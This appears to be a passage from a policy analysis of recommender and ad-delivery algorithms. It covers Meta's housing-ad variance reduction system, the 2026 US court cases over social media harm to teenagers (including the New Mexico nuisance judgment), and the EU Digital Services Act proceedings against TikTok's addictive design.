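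Meta trained this model by reinforcement learning, as the title of its technical paper indicates (*Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023)). In reinforcement learning, software learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward.

In the example of the flat, the system could multiply the bid for a man by 1.5. The ad would then be worth 10 × 1.5 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.17 and would beat the rival ad at 0.15. Or the system could halve the bid for a woman, so that the ad would be worth only 0.12 and would lose. Both adjustments bring the mix of men and women who see the ad closer to that of the eligible audience, but only the first shows the ad to someone who would otherwise have missed it.

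### Measuring the variance

The settlement measures the remaining gap with one number:

variance = ½ × sum over groups of |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose a housing ad has received 2,000 impressions with this invented distribution:

| Group | Eligible share | Delivered share | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 55% | 66% | 11 |
| Hispanic | 20% | 16% | 4 |
| Black | 15% | 8% | 7 |
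| Other | 10% | 10% | 0 |

The differences add up to 22 points. The variance is half of that, 11%, because the sum counts each misplaced impression twice, once as an excess in one group and once as a shortfall in another. To match the eligible audience exactly, Meta would have had to show 220 of the 2,000 impressions to people in other groups.

The variance can be low even when a small group loses much of its share. If Hispanic users had received their full 20% and white users 62%, the variance would have been only 7%, but Black users would still have received barely half of their share.

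### The targets and the results

The targets set a minimum share of ads, called coverage, that must have a variance of at most 10% or at most 5%, so some ads may have a higher variance. The table covers ads with more than 1,000 impressions, which are the vast majority of housing ads on Meta's platforms. The results come from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2023) and its October 2024 report of the same name.

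| Variance | Target, April 2023 | Result, Jan–Apr 2023 | Target, August 2023 | Target from December 2023 | Result, May–Aug 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 82.6% | 89.7% | 87.2% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, at most 5% | 73.2% | 81.6% | 79.1% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 72.2% | 77.2% | 76.1% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 54.3% | 56.7% | 57.5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

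A second set of targets, roughly one to six points lower, covered all ads with at least 300 impressions. Meta met every target in both periods.

Compliance with clear numerical targets can be checked by arithmetic, which is an advantage over a general promise to be fair. In 2026 a New Mexico court also demanded measurable requests, in a different kind of case. But even Meta's final targets allow almost a fifth of these ads to exceed 10% variance by estimated race. The results also don't show how much Meta improved, because they include no figures from before the system started.

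Guidehouse's checks were also limited because they relied on totals that Meta supplied. The firm recalculated each ad's variance from those totals and got exactly the same coverage as Meta. It could test Meta's method on artificial data but had no access to the individual records behind the real totals. Its reports are therefore stronger evidence for Meta's calculations than for the underlying counts.

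The privacy noise probably did not make Meta's compliance look better than it was. In Guidehouse's 2023 test on artificial data, the noise made compliance look worse by raising the average variance from 5.0% to 6.7%. The method of estimating race matters more. When Guidehouse raised the probability required to count someone as a member of a group from 50% to 60%, the average variance in its own calculations rose from 5.0% to 9.3%, and the share of ads within 10% fell from 96.0% to 59.5%. Guidehouse considered 50% reasonable because it is common practice, and artificial data may exaggerate the effect. Still, the test suggests that Meta's success on race depends partly on how it assigns people to groups.

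Peter Romer-Friedman, a civil rights lawyer who has brought several cases against the company, told ProPublica that the settlement showed that eliminating algorithmic bias had always been "a question of will" and not of feasibility. "Eliminating" overstates what the targets require, but his main point is sound, since Meta had a working system about six months after the court approved the settlement.

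### What outsiders found

Imana and colleagues ran the first independent test of the system on real ads. They could not turn it off for housing ads, because Meta may reject a housing ad that lacks the housing label. Instead, they used other ads, including ones for a hair product, golf, two universities and insurance, and ran each ad once with the label and once without. They drew the audiences from North Carolina's voter records, with equal numbers of Black and white people and of men and women. Each ad ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20, and the team made 36 comparisons, half for sex and half for race.

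The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without the label. With it, the variance was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The system made less difference for sex, where the variance was already below 5% in 15 of 18 comparisons without the label.

The researchers had no access to Meta's figures for the eligible audience, so they used the average of the labelled ads instead. This is a weakness, because ads will tend to look close to their own average. But they also calculated which of the uploaded voters had Meta accounts. Of those voters, 43% were Black, almost the same as the 42% average for the labelled ads. The finding that the system reduces variance therefore seems sound, at least for small ads.

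The label also reduced the number of people an ad reached by 9.8% on average and raised the cost of reaching a thousand people by 12.0%. These are almost the same finding, because the budgets were fixed. Meta collected the money either way, so the loss fell on advertisers and on the people who would otherwise have seen the ads. The hair-product ad normally went mostly to Black women, and in four of six comparisons the label led both groups to see less of it. Imana and colleagues call this levelling down, because the gap narrows without benefiting the group that was seeing the ad less.

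The researchers argue that losing about a tenth of an ad's reach is unnecessary, though a large reduction in discrimination may justify it. They split the $20 budget equally among Black women, Black men, white women and white men, and ran a separate campaign for each group. In the great majority of comparisons, this reached more people in every group than Meta's system did, at a lower cost per person. Ordinary advertisers often don't know the race of their audience, so Meta would have to split the budgets for them. It would then have to sort individuals by estimated race to deliver ads, which the current system avoids and which might raise legal problems.

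Imana and colleagues also found gaps in the terms of the settlement:

- The measure counts impressions, not people. If the eligible audience is half male, an ad that 100 men see once and one woman sees 100 times has a variance of zero.
- Every ad above the minimum size counts equally towards coverage, whether it has a thousand impressions or a million. In a sample of nearly 33,000 political ads, the largest 19% accounted for 78.9% of impressions. If housing ads follow a similar pattern, Meta could meet the 10% target for race while leaving most impressions uncorrected.
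- Nothing in the targets prevents levelling down.

There is no evidence that Meta neglected large ads. Coverage was slightly higher for ads with more than 1,000 impressions than for the wider group that included smaller ads, which is mildly reassuring. But a campaign with 1,000 impressions is still small, and the researchers' own ads averaged about 1,500, so neither source shows how the system treats the largest advertisers. Imana and colleagues recommend separate targets for ads of different sizes and a measure based on the number of people reached.

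### Correcting the result but not the prediction

Meta's system adjusts the bid but not the estimated action rate. In the example, the model still predicts that men will click half as often as women, and a second calculation counteracts the effect of that prediction. This is a redesign and not just a patch because it changes the formula that ranks ads, but one could object that the cause of the skew remains.

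The job and credit ads partly support this objection. Meta voluntarily extended the system to them, as planned in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023), but the settlement's targets did not apply. When Imana and colleagues labelled the hair-product ad as housing, Black users received 43–44% of its impressions. With a job or credit label they received 55–60%, close to the 60–65% without any label, and the variance stayed above 10%. The test used only one ad, repeated three times, but it suggests that the old skew largely returns wherever the correction is weak. Each new category of ads is also corrected only if someone decides that it should be.

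There are good reasons to correct the result anyway. Improving the model does not help a person who still never sees an ad for a flat, and changing the predictions would not remove the skew that comes from market prices. It is also unclear how the predictions should change. If they are already accurate, making them more accurate won't help, and the history of Special Ad Audience suggests that withholding information about protected traits is unlikely to be enough.

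A deeper redesign would choose which ads to show people by something other than predicted clicks. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, recommends that platforms ask users which ads for economic opportunities they want to see and act on the answers. Imana and colleagues suggest letting users turn off "relevance" for housing, job and credit ads. An optional setting would probably do little, since most people never change a recommender's controls. Turning relevance off by default could remove much of the skew that comes from predictions, though advertisers would pay to show more ads to people who are not looking for a flat.

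### After June 2026

The agreement was due to end on 27 June 2026, and it did not require Meta to keep the system running afterwards. The targets, the outside reviews and the court's power to enforce them lasted only for the agreement's term. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system, weakened it or switched it off.

The public record had become sparse well before then. The Justice Department's web page on the lawsuit was last updated in January 2025 and lists no review after the one for May to August 2024, which Guidehouse revised that December. Meta still had to submit a report every four months. When the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse last updated the court docket in its *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, in November 2025, the docket had no entry after January 2023, so apparently no dispute about compliance had reached the judge.

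Meta has some reasons to keep the system. It has already paid to build it, advertisers seem to bear much of the running cost, and the Fair Housing Act still applies. But with no published results, an outsider would have to buy ads, as Imana and colleagues did, to test whether housing ads still reach their eligible audience.

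## Two American court cases of 2026: liability without an order to change the algorithm

Meta agreed to its housing targets in a settlement, so no court had to decide whether the law required a redesign. Two American courts came closer to deciding this in 2026. A jury in Los Angeles found that Meta and YouTube had negligently harmed one young woman. A judge in Santa Fe found that Facebook and Instagram were harming New Mexico as a whole by damaging teenagers' mental health and exposing them to sexual exploitation. He ordered Meta to pay for treatment and change many features, but refused to order any change to the design of its algorithms.

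### What American law can demand of a design

Both cases relied mainly on tort law, which lets people sue others for causing harm. The most general tort is negligence, which means failing to take reasonable care and injuring someone as a result. In 1947 Judge Learned Hand proposed a test of reasonable care under which a company should take a precaution if its burden is smaller than the probability of the harm times the size of the harm. Lantern's developer had to apply much the same test when comparing the cost of a redesign with p × r × H.

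Product law deals with designs more directly. Its main modern summary is the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, published by the American Law Institute in 1998, which many courts follow in part. Under section 2, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks and leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. An injured person must therefore usually show that a feasible alternative existed, as well as that the product is dangerous.

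A seller has far fewer duties after the sale. Under section 10, it must warn customers of a substantial risk if a reasonable seller would do so. That depends on whether it knows or should know of the risk, whether it can identify people who are probably unaware of it, whether a warning would reach them in a form they could act on, and whether the risk justifies the burden of warning them. Under section 11, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a government order specifically requires the recall or the seller starts one voluntarily, and then only if it acts carelessly. A manufacturer that discovers a better design five years after selling a reasonably designed machine may therefore have to warn its customers, but it does not normally have to provide them with the better machine.

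These rules fit a feed badly because a lawnmower leaves the factory once, whereas Meta supplies its ranking again every time someone opens the app and can change it for everyone at once. It would make sense to treat each day's feed as a new sale and apply the full design standard to it. But courts disagree about whether an app is a product. In the Los Angeles litigation, Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected the product liability claims in 2023 but let the negligence claims continue.

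Public nuisance is the tort closest to the idea of social harm. It is an unreasonable interference with a right of the general public, such as the right to breathe reasonably clean air. The usual remedy is abatement, in which a court orders the person responsible to remove or reduce a continuing harm. A nuisance case is therefore a more direct way to get a redesign than a claim for damages, which compensate for past harm.

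Two protections limit all of these claims. One is Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which forbids courts to treat a platform as the publisher or speaker of what other people post. But in *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 didn't block a lawsuit over a Snapchat filter that displayed the user's speed and allegedly encouraged dangerous driving, because the claim concerned Snap's own design.

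The other protection is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict or compel speech, whether by statute or court order. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated a platform's selection and arrangement of posts under its own content rules as expression. It left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, a description that fits ranking by predicted engagement fairly well.

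A company can have difficulty claiming both protections for the same ranking. If the ranking is the company's own speech, the First Amendment may protect it, but Section 230 may not, because it covers other people's speech. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), after a ten-year-old died attempting a "Blackout Challenge" that TikTok's algorithm had shown her.

### One user's injury

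The plaintiff in Los Angeles, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., said a childhood addiction to social media had worsened her mental health problems. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that TikTok and Snap settled before the trial. Her lawyers focused their case against Meta and YouTube on features such as autoplay rather than the content of other people's posts. YouTube argued, among other things, that it is not a social media platform.

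In March, after a five-week trial, the jury found that negligence by both companies was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded $3 million in compensation and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. It assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube, making Meta's share of the total $4.2 million.

According to Scientific American, the jury found that the companies had been negligent in designing features such as infinite scroll and autoplay and had failed to warn users of the risks. A company that designed a feature carelessly should change it, but one that failed to warn users might only need a better warning. The verdict awarded the plaintiff money but required neither a redesign nor a warning, so the companies remained free to keep every feature.

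Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, asked Judge Kuhl to overturn the verdict or hold a new trial, but she refused in June. Mealey's *Challenges To $6M Verdict Rejected In ‘Addiction’ Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026) reports that she did not consider the claims barred by Section 230. Both companies filed notices of appeal in July.

The $6 million award in K.G.M.'s case won't make either company redesign anything, but the case was a test for thousands of similar lawsuits, and a thousand awards of that size would cost $6 billion. Even then, a company could choose to pay the damages and keep its design. Damages also require a person whose injury a jury can trace to the platform, so they would be of little use against a harm like political hostility, which has no obvious plaintiff.

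### The platform as a polluting factory

New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, sued Meta in December 2023. In March 2026, in the first phase of the trial, a jury found that Meta had misled people about the safety of its platforms. It counted 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and chose the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. Jurors counted the violations by estimating how many users under 18 would have stayed off a platform if Meta had properly informed them of the risks. The jury therefore penalized Meta for what it told people rather than for how it ranked posts.

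Judge Bryan Biedscheid decided the second phase, on public nuisance, without a jury. His ruling of 6 August, the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), relies heavily on a comparison Meta had suggested. Meta argued that a court can order a polluting factory to stop its emissions and repair the damage, but cannot demolish the factory, obstruct production or make the owner pay for unrelated illnesses. Biedscheid agreed. In his detailed version of the comparison, the platforms are the factory, the posts and advertisements are its products, and psychological harm and sexual exploitation are the pollution.

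Meta also argued that its apps are private services, so any harm to users is a collection of private injuries. This objection matters because a public nuisance must affect a public right. In the law's standard example, a polluted stream is not a public nuisance merely because it deprives a hundred landowners of water, but it becomes one if the pollution closes a public beach. Biedscheid found that the harm from Facebook and Instagram had similarly spread beyond individual users, to schools where teachers compete with phones for attention, hospitals where children in crisis sleep in corridors, and police officers who sort through reports of abuse.

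Biedscheid held that other platforms' part in the harm did not excuse Meta. Teenagers use YouTube and TikTok more than Instagram, and Snapchat is the main platform for sextortion, in which someone threatens to publish a victim's intimate images. He followed a Californian case against makers of lead paint, in which the court held each company liable if it was a substantial factor in creating the nuisance, even though others had contributed. He also held that Meta was not excused because many children in New Mexico were already vulnerable from poverty, violence or neglect, since a defendant takes its victims as it finds them. His reasoning is close to the moral argument that anyone who contributes to a harm has a duty to reduce it, even before each contributor's share is worked out.

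But Biedscheid did consider Meta's market share when he set the payment. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund, with $420 million for treatment, $90 million for screening and the rest for prevention, referrals and administration. The state had proposed a 15-year programme, but he allowed five years because a longer one would treat harms that don't yet exist. He reduced the amount further to reflect Meta's market share, though he gave no percentage. A court can divide a payment among several companies in this way, but it is much harder to see how it could order one company to carry out only its share of a redesign.

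The state's nuisance statute also requires that the defendant acted knowingly, and internal documents provided strong evidence that Meta did. Witnesses described a report showing that by 2018 Meta knew that autoplay, endless scroll and trivial notifications were "addictive-like". A 2020 presentation on teenage brains described how novelty and reward make teenagers vulnerable. Another, from August 2022, found that 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviour associated with problematic use. Meta could have known that its products may be habit-forming without knowing that they cause depression, but these documents make it hard for Meta to claim that it had no reason to investigate.

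### What the evidence on teenagers could show

The most precise figures came from Zachary Ward, a health statistics expert who testified for the state. He analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's schoolchildren and concluded that 1 in 10 children aged 11 to 17 had a mental health concern they would not have had without social media. Among children with at least one concern, the share was 21%. By these figures, nearly half of the children had at least one concern, so the category must include fairly common problems.

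| Problem among New Mexico's students | Share Ward attributed to social media |
|---|---|
| Symptoms of depression | 26% |
| Symptoms of anxiety | 20% |
| Less than eight hours' sleep | 15% |
| At least one risk factor for suicide | 22% |
| Disordered eating, middle school only | 40% |

Figures like these are called attributable fractions. The judgment does not give Ward's calculation, but the standard formula is:

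attributable fraction = p(R − 1) / (1 + p(R − 1))

Here p is the share of children exposed, and R is how many times as common the problem is among exposed children as among others. Suppose 80% are exposed and depression is 1.4 times as common among them. The fraction is then 0.32/1.32, or 24%. This assumes that social media causes the whole difference. If half of the difference arises because unhappy children spend more time on their phones, the correct R is 1.2 and the fraction falls to 14%.

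A survey taken at one time cannot easily separate these explanations. Ward also used the medical literature, and he adjusted for other influences, but only those the survey recorded. Other evidence had similar problems. High school students who used social media more than once an hour were 36% more likely to have symptoms of depression than those who used it less, but this does not show whether the heavy use or the symptoms came first. Major depressive episodes among young people in New Mexico more than doubled in about a decade, but many other things changed during those years, including the start of a pandemic. A psychiatrist testified that social media played a significant role in the conditions of about 30% of the children at her clinic, but children are seen there because they have problems, so they do not represent children in general.

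Jean Twenge, a psychologist who also testified for the state, cited studies that provide stronger evidence about cause. She said that most studies following teenagers over time find that social media use leads to depression, and that people in experiments who quit or cut down become less lonely and less depressed. Meta's experts replied that the research as a whole does not definitively establish that social media causes mental health harms. Biedscheid considered their approach too restrictive and preferred to look at all the evidence together.

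That is a reasonable way to decide a civil case, where the state does not have to prove its claim with scientific certainty. His remark that three of Meta's experts do not regularly treat patients is less persuasive, because treating patients is not a particularly good way to find out what causes a trend in a population. Research outside the courtroom is also mixed. Scientific American mentions evidence that young people who use social media in moderation report better well-being than those who don't use it.

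Ward's figures, even if right, concern social media as a whole. They don't separate Instagram from TikTok. To do that, the judge relied on Twenge and on school staff who said that Instagram caused them the most trouble. The figures also don't separate the effect of the ranking from the effects of everything else about an app, including the messages, the photographs and the lost sleep. They therefore support premise 1 of the argument for redesign, that the system contributes to a harm, better than they support premise 4, that a different design would reduce it. Testing premise 4 would require giving teenagers different rankings and comparing their health, and Meta is in the best position to do that.

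The evidence on sexual exploitation was more specific to the recommender. In June 2019 Meta's staff found that 26% of the accounts Instagram recommended to "groomers", adults who approach children for sexual purposes, belonged to teenagers. An employee wrote in October 2020 that the feature "People You May Know" was responsible for 80% of the adult–child connections that broke the company's rules. Both figures link the harm to a single function, recommending accounts, which the company could switch off for certain pairs of users.

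### Narayanan's alternatives

The state offered evidence that a different ranking was possible. Arvind Narayanan, whom the court accepted as an expert on social media algorithms, testified that Meta's recommender optimises for engagement among teenagers as well as adults. An internal presentation from 2023 described the ranking for teenagers as "especially driven by engagement terms".

In a passage that Biedscheid quoted in paragraph 59 of his findings, Narayanan listed several other things Meta could do:

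- optimise for educational goals, or give safety and well-being more weight;
- ask users more often what they truly value;
- rely less on impulsive reactions;
- measure value over the long run instead of in very short experiments.

He added that an algorithm gets better at whatever its developer sets it to optimise, so Meta's could get better at these goals, just as it now gets better at engagement.

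This is good evidence that Meta has a choice, and several of the ideas are practical. Milli and colleagues built a feed from users' stated preferences, and Stray and colleagues tested a ranking that rewards constructive posts. But those experiments mostly measured politics and user experience, not the mental health of 14-year-olds. Narayanan's list also doesn't give the details. "Well-being" needs a measure, a weight and some estimate of its effect before anyone can compare it with the existing objective. A court applying section 2 of the Restatement would want to know much more about any of these proposals before calling it a reasonable alternative design.

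### Why the court left the algorithms alone

Biedscheid found that recommendations can create harmful feedback loops, and he agreed with the state that they combine with autoplay, infinite scroll and like counts to encourage addictive use. But in paragraph 173 of the ruling he granted no relief on "the design and implementation of Meta's algorithms". He gave several reasons in paragraphs 160 to 173.

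He called the state's requests "vague and aspirational, rather than objective and measurable". The state could probably have avoided this problem by asking, for example, for a ceiling on the share of teenagers with signs of problematic use, which Meta had already measured. The housing settlement had shown that numerical targets can work for a learned system, and Biedscheid set one himself. He required Meta to improve its detection rate for new child abuse material by at least 5% from its starting level by the end of the five years. A target for problematic use would be harder to verify, because Meta defines the term and holds the data.

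Competition was another reason. Autoplay, infinite scroll and algorithmic recommendations are common across the industry, but only Meta was in court. Biedscheid feared that restricting these features on Facebook and Instagram alone could threaten the platforms' viability, and thought legislatures or regulators should set rules for everyone. The concern that users would move to rivals deserves to be taken seriously, but the judgment contains no estimate of how many teenagers would leave. Biedscheid also limited teenagers' time on Meta's apps despite the same concern, although that might also send them to TikTok.

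He also thought that the changes the state wanted to Meta's algorithms would probably violate Section 230 and the First Amendment, because they would directly alter how people see posts. Yet he had earlier rejected Meta's Section 230 defence on the ground that the state was attacking the platform's design, not its content. The two conclusions can be reconciled, because making a company pay for the effects of its design leaves it free to choose another one, while an order to rank posts differently replaces the company's preference with a judge's. This reasoning fits ranking better than infinite scroll, since a rule that a feed must pause after 50 posts would apply whatever the posts contained, much like a rule about notifications.

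Finally, Biedscheid compared the state's requests on algorithms to putting a factory in receivership, in which a court appoints an outsider to run a business. The comparison suits an open-ended request to supervise the ranking better than a request for a specific change, since courts have ordered polluters to alter their processes. He himself cited a 1974 case in which New Mexico's highest court upheld an order that required the city of Hobbs to improve the quality of its treated sewage and provide new water lines, but left the city running its own sewage plant.

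A deeper weakness of the factory comparison is that a factory can often fit a filter to its chimney and go on making the same product, while a feed's ranking produces both the harm and what users come for. The harm is therefore difficult to separate from the product, which gives a judge reason to be careful but also means that a filter may not be enough.

### What Meta has to do instead

Biedscheid largely adopted measures that Meta had proposed. They apply only to accounts in New Mexico and last for five years. The table lists the main ones.

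| Order | Type of measure |
|---|---|
| No push notifications to under-18s from 10 pm to 7 am or during school hours, apart from messages from connections and urgent alerts | Patch |
| Like counts hidden from under-18s unless a parent agrees | Patch |
| A limit of 90 hours a month for under-18s across Facebook and Instagram | Patch |
| No messages from unconnected adults to under-18s | Patch |
| No recommending of under-18s' accounts to unconnected adults | Limit on a recommender |
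| No romantic or sexualised chatbot conversations with under-18s | Patch or retraining, as Meta chooses |
| Links to safety information every week for under-18s and every month for adults | Disclosure |

The limit on notifications has some support from Meta's own research, which linked fewer notifications to fewer sessions and less time in the app. The 90-hour monthly limit allows an average of three hours a day, so it will matter mainly to the heaviest users. Nathaniel Lubin, an expert witness for the state, reports in *Why New Mexico v. Meta Matters* (2026) that the most active 1% of the state's teenagers spent more than 30 hours a week on the two platforms. Thirty hours a week is about 129 hours in a 30-day month, so the limit would reduce their time by at least 30%. But a teenager can still spend those 90 hours scrolling at three in the morning, and the ranking will still be designed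 to hold their attention until they reach the limit.

Most of these measures also depend on Meta knowing who is under 18. Biedscheid called age verification the key to making the platforms safe, but concluded that a federal children's privacy law prevented him from requiring much of it. He described the age checks he did order as "far from ideal or sufficient".

The judge relied mainly on disclosure to address the harms of the feed itself. Meta must tell users, parents and schools about its features and their risks, including how a user can reset the algorithm. Disclosure is a sensible response to the jury's finding that Meta had misled people, but a weak one to the judge's own finding that many teenagers find the apps "irresistibly compelling", because people can know that an app is compelling and still be unable to stop using it.

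### A limit on the recommender after all

The ban on recommending children to unconnected adults seems inconsistent with the refusal to order changes to the algorithms, because "People You May Know" is also a recommender system, which suggests accounts instead of posts. Meta can no longer let it suggest a 15-year-old in New Mexico to a 40-year-old stranger, even if the model predicts that the stranger is very likely to respond.

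It is still a patch in the sense used here. Meta can comply by removing under-18s from the candidates before the model scores them, as X's code removes posts older than 48 hours. The objective, training data and weights can stay the same. The model may still learn that a certain adult is interested in children, but the system can no longer use that prediction to recommend a child's account. The patch may be nearly as good as a redesign here because the harm comes from a kind of recommendation that a rule can describe, whereas no similar rule could identify the point at which someone has watched too many videos.

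The ban therefore shows that a court can limit a recommender's output without taking over the company. It also meets Biedscheid's own standards, because the state can check compliance with test accounts and Meta loses little that it could justifiably want to keep. He probably avoided the speech problem because the order concerns connections between people and not the display of posts. But leaving out posts creates a gap. In 2019, Meta's tests found that Instagram's Explore page also showed photographs of teenagers to people who followed children's accounts. Biedscheid also ordered Meta to make teenagers' accounts private by default, which should close most of that gap.

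### Too much or too little

Mike Masnick, who founded the technology blog Techdirt, thinks the judge went much too far. In his Techdirt article *New Mexico Judge Appoints Himself Meta's New Product Manager* (2026), he argues that judges don't understand the trade-offs in designing an app, and that forcing Meta to display warnings or hide likes compels or suppresses speech. He adds that most research does not support the claim of harm and that another judge might have believed the other side's experts. He asks readers who like this ruling whether they would trust every other judge with the same power.

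The last point is the strongest, particularly for ranking, where a judge with political aims could do real damage. It is weaker against the measures Biedscheid ordered, many of which came from Meta, as Masnick acknowledges. Masnick and Biedscheid also have similar views of what judges can competently do, since both think a court should not design a feed.

Lubin regrets that the court left recommendation algorithms, autoplay and infinite scroll alone, and he points out the tension between the judge's two conclusions about speech law. He would like legislatures to make clear that Section 230 does not protect such designs. Only Congress can change Section 230, however, and even Congress cannot remove a First Amendment problem with an ordinary statute. Torrez called the judgment historic but complained that decades-old laws still limit his power to protect children online, according to Raw Story's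 *Meta branded 'public nuisance' and bludgeoned with 'historic' $567 million judgment* (2026).

### Settlements and appeals

Within three weeks, a much larger case produced similar measures without a verdict. Jackson (2026) explains in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* that on 26 August Meta settled with 47 state attorneys general, the District of Columbia and three territories for up to about $17 billion, without admitting wrongdoing. The states had accused Meta of designing features to exploit teenagers' vulnerabilities and concealing research on the harm. According to AEI, a Washington think tank, the judge approved the agreement, which had interrupted a trial in Oakland in its second week.

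WNYC's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* lists terms that include notification blocks at night and during school hours, a ban on showing like counts on minors' posts, and an independent auditor with wide access to information. In the New Mexico case, Biedscheid had refused to appoint a monitor. The settlement also lets young users choose a feed that is not personalised by an algorithm. This option comes closer to changing the ranking algorithm than anything in the New Mexico judgment, but users have to select it.

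The settlement also left infinite scroll in place, Jennifer King of Stanford University told Tech Policy Press. The same article reports that about $5 billion of the total depends on Meta's competitors, including TikTok and YouTube. If the settlement helps bring rivals under similar rules, it will weaken the argument that a court can't fairly restrict one company alone. Jackson notes that some observers object to the settlement because the states won concessions that a law or court order could not constitutionally impose. That may be correct, but a company can agree to limits on its speech that a government could not force on it, so bargaining may get around the obstacle that stopped Biedscheid.

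Another verdict was expected in Los Angeles in the autumn. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026) reports that jury selection began on 28 October in two teenagers' case against Meta and Snap. Meta had settled with one teenager days earlier and settled with the other on 30 October, leaving Snap as the only defendant. The first school district chosen for a trial had already settled with all the companies. In October, a judge in a separate New Mexico case about privacy and hate speech ordered Meta to pay $25 billion, and the company said it would appeal.

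Meta also said it would appeal against the August judgment. The orders' five-year term pauses during an appeal if the company posts a bond, so any orders that survive could remain in place well beyond 2031. The appeals in the K.G.M. case concern liability and money, so the New Mexico case is more likely to lead a higher court to consider whether a judge may order a company to change its ranking. Meta won on that point and has no reason to raise it, so the state would have to challenge that part of the judgment.

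## TikTok's feed and the European duty to reduce systemic risks

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires the largest platforms in the European Union to assess every year how their design might harm the public, and to reduce the risks they find, even if no one has sued them. The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces this duty. In November 2026 it told TikTok its preliminary view that the company needed to change the signals its feed relies on. This is close to the kind of order the judge in New Mexico refused to make.

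### From risk assessment to fine

The procedure has seven parts:

1. **Designation.** The strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the Commission has designated them as "very large". TikTok, Facebook, Instagram, X and YouTube are on the list. The Commission has also designated ChatGPT, as a search engine, according to Bot Mutiny's *European Commission Preliminarily Finds TikTok's For You Feed Breaches Digital Services Act* (2026).
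2. **Risk assessment.** Under Article 34, a company must assess systemic risks at least once a year, and also before it launches a feature that is likely to affect them critically. These risks include illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, to elections and civic discourse, to public health, to minors and to people's mental well-being.
3. **Mitigation.** Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those risks. Its list of examples, reprinted in Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment*, includes testing and adapting recommender systems. One of the Act's recitals, which are explanatory passages without binding force, goes further. In the text that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, platforms may need to "correct the criteria used in their recommendations".
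4. **Outside checks.** The company pays an independent auditor to examine its compliance every year. The Commission can also order it to explain its algorithms and give access to them, as Freshfields' *DSA decoded 10 algorithmic transparency under the DSA* describes.
5. **A feed without profiling.** Article 38 obliges the company to offer at least one version of its recommender that does not use profiling, meaning predictions about a person from their personal data (Verfassungsblog (2023)).
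6. **Preliminary findings.** If the Commission suspects a breach, it can open formal proceedings and later send the company its preliminary findings. The company may read the file and reply in writing, while the Commission consults a board of national regulators.
7. **Commitments or a decision.** The company can offer commitments, which the Commission may make binding. Otherwise the Commission may adopt a non-compliance decision and impose a fine of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. The amount depends on the nature, gravity, recurrence and duration of the breach, according to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), a December release about scam advertisements.

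Preliminary findings are therefore closer to an accusation than to a verdict. Even if a final decision found that TikTok had breached the risk rules, the law adopted by the European Parliament and Council would leave the company to draw up an action plan, which the Commission would then accept or reject. This avoids part of what worried the New Mexico court, because judging a proposed design is easier than inventing one.

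TikTok has twice resolved cases by making commitments to the European Commission. In 2024 it permanently withdrew its TikTok Lite rewards programme, which gave users points for watching and liking videos, from the EU. In December 2025, seven months after the preliminary findings, it settled a dispute about advertising transparency by making commitments with deadlines of 2 to 12 months (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Commission accepts TikTok’s commitments on advertising transparency under the Digital Services Act*). Neither case concerned the ranking of the main feed, which matters far more to TikTok's business.

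### Addictive design

The European Commission opened its main proceedings against TikTok on 19 February 2024 and reached its first findings on the app's design nearly two years later. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), published on 6 February, lists infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the highly personalised recommender as addictive features. The Commission believes these features encourage people to keep scrolling on "autopilot" by constantly rewarding them with new videos.

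The Commission based its findings on TikTok's risk assessments, internal data and answers to its questions, along with published research and interviews with experts on subjects such as behavioural addiction. It found that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how much time minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. This is probably the strongest part of the February case, because TikTok has those numbers and a company that wanted to know whether teenagers were using its app compulsively would check them early on. The claim about autopilot is more tentative, since the Commission writes only that the effect "may lead to compulsive behaviour".

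TikTok already offered screen-time tools and parental controls. The Commission considered the screen-time tools too easy to dismiss and thought the parental controls demanded time and skill that many parents lack. It suggested disabling infinite scroll "over time", introducing effective breaks (including at night), and adapting the recommender system, but did not specify how the recommender should change. A TikTok spokesperson called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and said the company would challenge them by every available means (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*).

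In July the Commission added findings about minors' accounts. Teenagers can make their accounts public, and TikTok can recommend videos by 16- and 17-year-olds to any user, according to IDPC's *European Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026).

### Rabbit holes

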